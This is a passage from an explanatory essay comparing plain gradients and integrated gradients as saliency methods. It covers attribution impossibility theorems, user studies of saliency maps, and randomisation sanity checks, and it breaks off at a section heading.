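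Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the null is false, and its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null when the null is true. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A rule that ignores the attributions and rejects 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and any such coin toss gives two numbers that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for complete and linear methods, every rule satisfies

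$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

when both are guaranteed values that have to hold for every model in the class. No rule can therefore promise to beat a coin.

The theorem requires that the class of possible models include piecewise linear functions, which holds for ordinary ReLU networks, and that the reference lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood. If the whole path from the reference to the input lay inside the neighbourhood, the attribution would reflect only local behaviour and could reveal whether the output had risen.

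### Why any attribution fits any local behaviour

The proof rests on a stronger result: a model can have any behaviour at all near the input together with any attribution at all. Suppose the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. Linearity lets us treat each function separately, and completeness then fixes the attribution of feature $j$ with reference $x'$:

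$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$$

If a method averages over several references, the last term becomes an average. Either way, the attribution depends only on the function's values at the input and the reference. A piecewise linear function can have any shape near the input and then continue in a straight line to whatever value at the reference produces the desired attribution.

The five models below have one feature each, with an input of 2 and a reference of 0. Straight lines join the points.

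| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(1.9)$ | $f(2)$ | $f(2.1)$ | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 | 1 |

Models A, B and C have the same output at the input and the same integrated gradients, but near the input one rises, one falls and one is flat. Models A, D and E behave identically near the input, yet their attributions are 1, 0 and −2. Model D's attribution is zero even though its output is sensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues stress this case because readers naturally take a near-zero score to mean that the model doesn't use the feature.

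To get from here to the theorem, suppose a rule rejects the null hypothesis "the output is flat near the input" with probability $h$ when the attribution is 1. The null hypothesis is true for model C, and the rule keeps it with probability $1 - h$, so the rule's guaranteed specificity is at most $1 - h$. The null hypothesis is false for model A, and the rule rejects it with probability $h$, so its guaranteed sensitivity is at most $h$. The guaranteed sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1. No rule can do better, because both models have the same attribution.

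### Where the gradient succeeds

The last column of the table separates models A, B and C. If the derivative at the input is positive, the output rises with the feature in some neighbourhood of the input, and if it is negative, the output falls. So if the task covers only small enough changes to the feature, the sign of the gradient always gives the right direction. Integrated gradients can still fail on this task because, however narrow the neighbourhood, we can draw versions of models A and B that fit inside it and have the same attribution.

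However, how narrow the neighbourhood has to be depends on the model, which a person who sees only the map doesn't know. For a neighbourhood of fixed width, the gradient can fail too. For example, a function could rise with slope 1 within 0.001 of the input and fall everywhere else in the neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete, but the gradient can still be unreliable over the distance a person cares about.

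Knowing something about the model can also make integrated gradients useful for prediction. If the model is linear with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the attribution is $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, so anyone who knows the input $x_j$ and the reference $x'_j$ can divide by their difference to get the weight. With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and references that average 5, the attribution is −4 even though increasing the feature raises the output. Judging the direction of a feature's effect from the signs of the attribution and the input alone is therefore only safe when the references average zero.

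Anyone who can run the model can take a simpler approach and change the feature to see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues analysed this approach for models with a limit on how steep they can be. Their test tries random values of the feature within the neighbourhood and reports that the model uses the feature if the output ever varies. Such a report is always correct, and if each query has a probability $q$ of exposing the variation, $n$ queries find it with probability $1 - (1 - q)^n$. With $q = 0.1$, 30 queries find it about 96% of the time. This test is useful to developers, but it weakens the practical case for the plain gradient, since software that can compute a gradient can also run the model on the altered input. The gradient's advantage is that one backward pass covers every feature.

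### Trained networks

A theorem about the worst model in a class may have little relevance to the networks that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on real data. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy and computed integrated gradients and SHAP for various features. They then used simple rules to infer from these attributions whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and whether it is sensitive to the feature at all. They compared these answers with the networks' real behaviour.

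Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with a wine-quality dataset for the direction task and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for the sensitivity task. In addition to accuracy, they plotted sensitivity against specificity, because accuracy alone can make a method look better than it is. If a network ignores 80% of features, someone who always answers "not sensitive" is right 80% of the time without looking at any attribution.

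These results are evidence against using integrated gradients to predict the effect of small changes, but they don't show that the plain gradient would do better. In an image network, the slope of the output with respect to a pixel may change so quickly that its value at the input poorly predicts the effect of even a modest change in that pixel's brightness.

These experiments applied a mechanical rule to the attributions instead of testing people, so the results measure how much information the attributions contain about one narrow kind of question. A person also sees the photograph and knows what dogs look like, and may do better than the rule for reasons unrelated to the map.

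### Two linear approximations of the same model

Defenders of integrated gradients can fairly reply that Sundararajan and colleagues offered it as a way to divide up the difference between two outputs, which it does exactly, and never as a guide to small changes. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) makes this reply precise. It shows that eight popular methods, including plain and integrated gradients, replace the model with a linear function that approximates it over some set of nearby inputs. The methods differ in which inputs they include and how they measure the error.

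For the gradient-based methods, the error is the squared distance between the model's gradient and the weights $w$ of the linear function. Suppose the nearby inputs are copies of $x$ with random noise $\xi$ added. The best weights then minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\big\lVert \nabla f(x + \xi) - w \big\rVert^2$$

The mean minimises the average squared distance, so $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies. With normally distributed noise, this is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the average approaches the plain gradient.

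Integrated gradients with a reference of zero uses a different set of inputs, copies of $x$ scaled by a random number between 0 and 1. In the example of $2x - x^2$, these copies run from 0 to 1.5, and the slope falls from 2 to −1. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives the attribution of 0.75. If the scaling factors are all very close to 1, the result is input times gradient, here −1.5. Choosing a method therefore means choosing the altered inputs on which the explanation should approximate the network.

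Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can fit a model well in every neighbourhood unless the model belongs to the class of simple models used to imitate it. An explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood will have, in some other neighbourhood, an error at least as large as the gap between the model and its best simple imitation over all inputs. They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood.

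They demonstrated this on two tabular datasets, covering life expectancy in different countries (2,938 observations, 20 features) and home-equity loans (9,871 observations, 24 features). For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they replaced these features with zero, the output changed least for integrated gradients, input times gradient and three methods based on removing features, so these methods were better at finding features that don't matter. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern when they altered the highest-ranked features, and it held across datasets and models.

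This reversal affects how we should read tests that delete pixels and measure the fall in the score. These are whole-prediction tests, so they favour methods that compare the input with a reference. In the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, integrated gradients consistently ranked pixels better than input times gradient, but the results don't show which method is better for slight changes to the photograph. A test that added small amounts of noise would favour the plain gradient. Human studies have the same problem. A study that covers part of a vehicle and asks people whether the detector will still find it is closer to a removal test than to a small change, so a null result for the plain gradient there would not show that the method fails to predict the effects of small changes.

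Han and colleagues also make an argument about new inputs. If the model is linear, the plain gradient returns its weights, while integrated gradients returns the weights multiplied by the input. They confirmed this with a linear regression on the life-expectancy data. In the café example, someone who knows the gradient can predict Tuesday's takings from 80 coffees and 6 lunches directly, as 3 × 80 + 20 × 6 = 360. Someone who has Monday's attributions of 300 and 40 must first divide them by Monday's sales. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or a version of integrated gradients without the final multiplication. The argument is sound for nearly linear models, but a deep image network has different slopes at each photograph, so the weights from one don't simply carry over to the next.

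### How far a gradient reaches

The gradient's main weakness is that it loses its advantage as the change to the input grows. Saturation is one example, and the table for $2x - x^2$ shows the same problem on a curve with no flat stretch. When $x$ reaches 0, the gradient predicts a rise of 1.5, but the output falls by 0.75.

We can work out the safe distance if we know how fast the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of $x$, then for a change of $h$

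$$\big|f(x + h) - f(x) - h f'(x)\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2$$

The gradient is therefore certain to give the right direction when $|h| < 2|f'(x)|/\beta$. For $2x - x^2$, the slope changes by exactly 2 per unit and the gradient at 1.5 is −1, so the safe distance is 1, which matches the switch in the table.

A model with a fine ripple has a much shorter safe distance. The function $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ stays within 0.001 of the line $x$, so someone predicting it should ignore the ripple. But its slope swings between −4 and 6, and at $x = 0$ the gradient is 6 with a guaranteed safe distance of about 0.0005. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 gives almost exactly 1, since it depends only on the function's values at the two endpoints. For a model like this, averaging slopes is clearly better than using a single slope, even for predicting fairly small changes.

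Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) state this weakness as a general theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They imagine a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The user learns the model's output at one input, which rules out some members of the class, and then receives an explanation. They call the explanation informative if it further restricts what the model could do on a random sample of other inputs.

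By this standard, a gradient is completely uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, even if its slope is limited. The proof changes the function in a tiny region around the input, which can give the gradient any permitted value without changing the outputs at the other sample points. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit, $\beta$ above, on how fast the slope can change. The user also has to know this limit, because a gradient of −1 supports different conclusions if the safe distance is 1 than if it is 0.0005, and a saliency map doesn't show that distance.

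Günther and colleagues proved that if one gradient is uninformative for a class of functions because the functions' slopes can change arbitrarily fast, any finite number of gradients is uninformative too. The theorem concerns what a user can exclude with certainty. Someone who studies ten examples with maps before predicting the eleventh may still learn from them, because people learn from examples by judging what is likely, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Günther and colleagues leave explanations that shift probabilities to future work, restrict their results to tabular data, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints, for instance when debugging.

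Their theorem doesn't make integrated gradients the better choice. They expect many of their negative results to apply to any explanation that can be computed from the gradient at the input. Integrated gradients also uses gradients at other points, so it falls outside that group, but a similar argument seems to apply. With two or more features, the path from the reference to the input is a line that random inputs almost never fall on, and a sufficiently flexible model could change along that line without changing anywhere else that matters.

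### Moving the reference closer

Users of integrated gradients who care about small changes can choose a reference closer to the input. As the reference approaches the input, the attribution divided by the distance between them approaches the plain gradient. In the example of $2x - x^2$, moving the reference from 0 to 1 changes the attribution from +0.75 to −0.25, which has the same sign as the gradient.

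*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) develops this idea for medical models. It proposes a counterfactual as the reference, meaning a version of the input that is as similar as possible but receives a different prediction. For a patient whom a model classes as ill, this might be a nearly identical patient whom it classes as healthy. The attributions then divide up the difference between these two patients, which is closer to what a doctor would want to know than a comparison with a record full of zeros.

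Software seldom finds the perfect counterfactual, so the paper also studies approximate ones. If the slopes are bounded and cannot change too fast, a reference closer to the perfect counterfactual has a smaller upper limit on the error in its attributions, though the actual error isn't always smaller. Günther and colleagues found much the same condition necessary for gradients, so both methods rely on the model being fairly smooth.

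### From the derivative to the map

The best argument for the plain gradient is that its sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased. A map of absolute values, in the style of Simonyan and colleagues, removes the sign, so models A and B in the table above would look identical. For text, taking the length of the gradient vector also removes it. A study that finds such maps unhelpful has therefore tested only the gradient without its sign.

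The sign of a single pixel's gradient may be of little use to a viewer anyway. People usually want to know whether the classifier would still answer "dog" if the ears were hidden or the grass were snow, rather than what happens if one pixel gets 1% brighter. Hiding the ears or replacing the grass changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, whereas the sum at the start of this section covers many pixels at once only if every change is small. Comparing the image with a reference is a more natural way to model a hidden ear, provided that the reference resembles whatever hides it.

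A new photograph is a harder case for both methods because neither linear approximation covers it. It is neither a slightly altered copy of a photograph the person has studied nor a point on the line between that photograph and a black image. To predict the network's answer, the person has to notice a pattern across several maps that also holds for other photographs, such as a reliance on snow when the label is "wolf". A map can help with that if it reliably highlights the snow, even when its numbers are poor estimates of what any particular change would do.

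## The case that neither helps much

Advocates of integrated gradients and of the plain gradient both assume that a better map will help a person make better predictions. Sceptics doubt this, because people may ignore the map, misread it, or learn something from it that doesn't apply to the next photograph. In those cases, it hardly matters which formula produced the map. Experiments with people give the sceptics a good deal of support, although few showed participants maps from both methods.

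### Quality testers for a dog classifier

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study in which 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, were asked to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. Testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predicted breed for each and saliency maps made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

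The classifier was a ResNet-50, a common image network, that sorted dogs into ten breeds. Testers saw it in five conditions:

- **Normal:** the network trained on ordinary photographs.
- **Backgrounds:** every breed in the training photographs had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle.
- **Random labels:** the breed labels in the training data were random.
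- **Reset layer:** the last layer of the trained network had random weights.
- **Unfamiliar breeds:** the normal network received breeds that it had never seen.

In the last three conditions, the models often predicted the wrong breed. Testers rejected them mainly for that reason and rarely cited the maps. The background model was harder to judge because testers saw its predictions for photographs with the same breed-specific backgrounds as in training. It presumably named most of those breeds correctly, so the maps were the main clue that something was wrong.

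| Map | Normal model, median | Normal model, mean | Background model, median | Background model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

With the plain gradient, the median ratings for the two models differ by two points. With integrated gradients, the medians are the same, and the mean is slightly higher for the faulty model. For each model, ratings differed significantly between the two methods. This result favours the plain gradient and counts against the claim that the choice of method makes no difference.

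The result also comes from a small sample and one model of each kind. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell how much of the two-point gap the maps produced. The published figures for the random-label model contradict each other, because SmoothGrad has a median of 2 and a mean of 1.31, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Ratings also don't measure whether testers can predict the model's output. A tester might distrust the background model without realising that it would probably call a beagle in the snow a Great Pyrenees.

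Sceptics can point out that people acted only weakly on what the maps showed. For all three kinds of map, most testers said the background model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet some still recommended the model, and testers as a group rejected it less firmly than they rejected the models with visibly wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this reliance on labels may be specific to dog breeds, since people who can't judge the labels might pay more attention to the maps.

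### Whether the maps showed the fault

Adebayo and colleagues also checked whether the maps marked the backgrounds, and by their measure both methods did. They used a separate network that distinguished birds from dogs. Every bird in its training data appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of pictures correctly when they contained only the background, so it had clearly learned to use the background. The team then compared each map with an ideal mask that gave all the importance to the background. On a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical, the plain gradient averaged 0.62 and integrated gradients 0.70, while random noise scored almost zero.

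The follow-up, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), makes those scores look less impressive. In one experiment, the team added a small text tag to the training images of a single class, as if a hospital had stamped its name on certain X-rays. They trained some models that relied on the tag and others that ignored it. They then gave both kinds of model images that had the tag, and compared the resulting saliency maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

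| Images | Plain gradient, model uses tag | Plain gradient, model ignores tag | Integrated gradients, model uses tag | Integrated gradients, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A map that helps people find the fault should score high when the model uses the tag and low when it doesn't. Integrated gradients came closest on the hand X-rays, with a gap of 0.21 between the two scores. On the dog photographs, neither method distinguished the two models, and the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the model ignored the tag. A misleading map can therefore score high. When the spurious feature was a blurred background, which is harder to see, neither method scored above 0.31, even for models that relied on it.

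The same paper includes a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale, and the researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or the predictions alone, so the study did not test plain gradients or integrated gradients.

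With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the faulty one, with or without the warning. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4 whether or not they were warned. The maps therefore seem to have made people somewhat warier, but only enough to lower the rating to the middle of the scale. Only a warning combined with concept scores brought the faulty model's rating down to 2. Concept scores measure how strongly the output depends on an idea that the user supplies through sample images, so a user can test for a hospital tag this way only if they already suspect it.

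### Predicting the next photograph

None of these participants had to predict a network's output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar training images, six that the network had labelled correctly and six that it had mislabelled. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 images. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, since it could have revealed the answer.

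People with maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Even if the benefit holds up, people with maps were still far from understanding the network. Across both groups, accuracy was 79.4% on photographs that the network labelled correctly, 46.9% where it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% where it missed one that was. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, better than either group.

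The maps did change what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of the features listed by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% for people without maps. People with maps mentioned colour and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps draw attention away from properties such as contrast and brightness, which can affect the output but don't belong to any particular region. If so, the problem would apply to both gradient methods, since each assigns its scores to individual pixels. The study's maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and it did not test either gradient method.

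Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods, again leaving out plain and integrated gradients. They showed 166 people, mostly information technology graduates, maps made with Grad-CAM, guided back-propagation or LIME, which alters parts of an image and measures how the output changes. Participants saw three photographs of a class with their maps, then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and judged which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

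Grad-CAM did best, by a small margin. Its users misjudged about 37% of the further photographs, compared with about 39% for guided back-propagation and 40% for LIME, and only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Their estimates of accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 and 21 for the other two groups. Even with Grad-CAM, then, people made many mistakes. But the study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped.

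The study by Kares and colleagues casts doubt on choosing a saliency method by its scores on automatic tests. Guided back-propagation had the best result on four of the seven measures they computed, including a deletion score of 0.069 against 0.127 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But its users were no better at judging the network than users of the other methods, and trust and satisfaction didn't differ measurably between methods.

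### A map that ignores the classifier

If a map helps people because it contains information about the network, a map without that information should not help them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included such a map. It came from a separate network that highlights the most eye-catching object in a photograph, regardless of the classifier's output.

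The study's 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Some saw only this, while others also saw a saliency map or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The researchers had subtly altered some of the photographs to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
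|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class's score. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday things, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant, and similar training images helped more than Grad-CAM did. On dog breeds, people did worse with either extremal perturbation or similar images than with no explanation. Among eleven machine learning researchers, those shown similar images scored 77% and those shown Grad-CAM scored 68%, but each group had only five or six people.

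The maps look more useful when the results are weighted to match ordinary, unaltered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy then rises from about 85% without a map to between 87% and 89% with one. But the map that ignores the classifier also raised accuracy into this range. At least part of the benefit may therefore have come from drawing people's attention to the main object, which helps them decide whether the label is correct but does not show them how the network chose it.

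Participants in this task already knew the model's output, so they were not predicting it. Nguyen and colleagues also dropped plain gradients and integrated gradients after a pilot study because they found the maps too noisy to be useful. They cite an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues in which people guessed ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. Adding integrated gradients maps did not significantly improve the guesses.

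### A map that contains the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, instead built maps designed to be informative. They gave 43 people with machine learning experience two tasks involving networks that detect buses and trains. In the first, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about a photograph. In the second, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

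The team used SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps, as well as "oracle" maps that it drew using simple rules and the correct answers. In the first task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated which network to choose. In the second, a highlighted vehicle meant blurring might change the answer, while scattered highlights meant it would not. Some groups saw maps only on the 32 training examples, and others saw them on the test questions too.

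| Maps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the six groups with maps differed significantly from the group without them. In the first task, even people shown oracle maps, which were drawn from the answer itself, chose correctly only about three times in four, and they interpreted the maps in widely different ways. A sceptic would find this striking, because no improvement in the attribution formula could produce a more informative map.

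The samples are too small to give that argument much support. With about six people in each group, the margins of error are around ten percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. SmoothGrad users scored 80.0% in one version of the first task and 48.9% in the other. This gap could mean that seeing maps during the test confused people, but it may be mostly noise.

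Participants' descriptions of the networks suggest one way that maps can hinder people. In the second task, blurring didn't change the answer when the network had found no bus or train. Five in six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had maps for every image concentrated on reading each one and so missed simpler patterns across images. In the first task, by contrast, the oracle maps led more people to notice that one network confused cars with buses and trains, although their choices didn't improve significantly.

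Im and colleagues considered plain gradients and integrated gradients but chose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because their maps were less noisy and highlighted fewer regions. Nguyen and colleagues had made a similar choice. Noisier maps may well do worse, given how little the cleaner-looking ones helped, but these studies didn't test that. The dog-breed testers gave more discriminating ratings with plain gradients than with integrated gradients, which is a reason not to assume it. Later experiments did test integrated gradients on prediction tasks, and in some of them the method also failed to help, such as Colin and colleagues' ImageNet task and Arora and colleagues' experiment with a BERT text classifier.

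### Where maps have helped

Saliency maps have had some successes. In a demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves, and people trusted it less after seeing LIME maps that highlighted the snow. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that the researchers had built this classifier to have one obvious bias, and that a network with many classes may be much harder to understand. Nguyen and colleagues list other successes outside photography, where attributions helped people detect fake reviews and predict from medical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen.

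In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes. The doctors graded the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. They worked without help, with the grades predicted by a neural network, or with those grades and a heat map made with integrated gradients.

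Modern Retina (2019) reported the results for moderate disease. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with the disease that the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of eyes without it that they cleared.

| Help given to the doctors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

The predicted grades alone raised the doctors' sensitivity by 8.1 percentage points. Adding the heat map raised it by another 1.2 points and lowered specificity by 0.6 points. According to a summary by Ophthalmology 360, the two kinds of help were equally effective in most cases. The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that the doctors became less accurate on patients without the disease when they had the network's help. Their confidence still increased, and it was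 highest with the heat map.

The doctors in the trial had to diagnose the eye. They didn't have to predict the network's grade, which they could already see in both assisted conditions. A heat map could improve a diagnosis by pointing to a small haemorrhage that the doctor had overlooked, even if the doctor had no idea how the network would grade the next patient. The trial also didn't test plain-gradient maps, which might have pointed to the same haemorrhage.

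## Does the sharper picture show the model or the photograph?

On photographs, integrated gradients usually gives a cleaner picture than the plain gradient. Its bright pixels cluster on the object, while a plain-gradient map is often a scatter of dots in which the object is hard to find. This may be because the network depends on the object's pixels, or because the formula copies the object from the photograph. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns of confirmation bias, since people tend to trust a map that highlights the regions they would have looked at themselves.

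### Multiplying by the photograph

The last step of integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference, which is its brightness if the reference is black. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a network's score is 0.5 times the brightness of pixel A plus 0.5 times the brightness of pixel B.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
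| Brightness in the photograph | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, white reference | −0.05 | −0.45 |

The network treats the two pixels identically, and the plain gradient gives both 0.5. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives A nine times as much attribution as B, and a white reference reverses the order. If the software dims the photograph according to the attributions, as Sundararajan and colleagues did in 2017, it multiplies by brightness a second time, and A appears 81 times as bright as B.

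The multiplication is needed for the attributions to correctly divide up the rise in the score from a black image to this photograph. But a person who has the photograph can already see that A is brighter. Everything they could learn about the network from the map is in the average gradient, and the multiplication mixes this with brightness. The attributions change abruptly where a white dog meets a dark hedge, even if the gradient doesn't, so the dog's outline appears on the map.

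### Scrambling the network

If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on the image network Inception v3. They replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks until no learned weights remained. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

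The plain-gradient maps changed visibly, but with integrated gradients and input times gradient, a viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph of a junco after the team had randomised several blocks. The team also measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between the old and new integrated gradients maps stayed high when the team ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The learned weights therefore determined which pixels counted for or against the class, but the bird's outline survived without many of those weights.

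In another test, Adebayo and colleagues left the weights alone and shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels, so they had learned nothing useful about what a digit looks like. The signs in the integrated gradients maps changed, but the digit was still plainly visible. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. They then multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients. The image's structure dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black.

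### Disputes over the test

Adebayo and colleagues had already made a similar claim in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In a reply titled *A Note about* that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the result to two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and counting pixels that are black in both the digit and the reference. Those pixels receive zero whatever the network does. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and these shared zeros raise the correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the entries is set to zero in both.

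When Sundararajan and Taly randomised the output layer and counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because both maps still contained the same photograph. Multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers produces maps with an average correlation of 0.424. This result helps answer the criticism that integrated gradients ignores the network, but it also shows how similar the photograph alone can make two maps when their signs are removed.

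Sundararajan and Taly recommended showing positive and negative attributions separately. In their signed maps of the digit 8, parts of it flipped from positive to negative as they randomised the network. They also called for research on how viewers interpret such differences. A study that shows people only the absolute values of integrated gradients removes the signs, which best distinguish a trained network from a random one.

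The outcome of the test also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an untrained network may respond to a handwritten digit because nothing else is in the picture, and a correct map of the trained network would highlight the digit too. They built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ, for example by placing an espresso beside a baboon and training a network to name only the espresso. The plain gradient passed on these tasks, and so did guided back-propagation, which had failed the original test. They did not try integrated gradients.

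Passing a randomization test may also mean little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets an excellent score on the usual measure of similarity between maps, because noise doesn't resemble anything. The gradients of ReLU networks are statistically much like noise, so the plain gradient may pass partly because it is speckled. When Binder and colleagues blurred patches of photographs and measured the effect on the network's output, guided back-propagation predicted the effects considerably better than the plain gradient, input times gradient or integrated gradients.

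They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same after some randomisation. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map will be dark over the lake before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, whose shortcuts let signals bypass each layer, randomising a single layer left even the class scores correlated with their old values.

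*FedXCrop* (2026), a crop-disease study, compared SmoothGrad maps of 40 apple images before and after randomising parts of the network. When the researchers randomised the classifier and the last block of layers, the maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals. The study concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the map. But when the researchers randomised the next few blocks, the correlation fell to 0.32. The photographs hadn't changed, so a drop that large must mean that the learned weights in the middle of the network shaped the maps, as we would expect from Binder and colleagues' argument.

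A saliency map can show edges even when the gradient is not multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues showed that in a network with one layer of small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even a plain-gradient map can trace outlines in a network with random filters.

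Recent tests on weather-forecasting networks don't clearly favour either method. In *GeoXplain* (2026), plain-gradient maps from the trained network had almost no similarity to those from the fully randomised network (0.009 on average). *GNN-VIEW* (2026) tested integrated gradients on another weather model and also compared the maps with the input to check whether they copied it. Both integrated gradients and input times gradient did well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a method can pass randomisation tests and still be useless for a practical task such as predicting the network.

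### Black pixels and other blind spots

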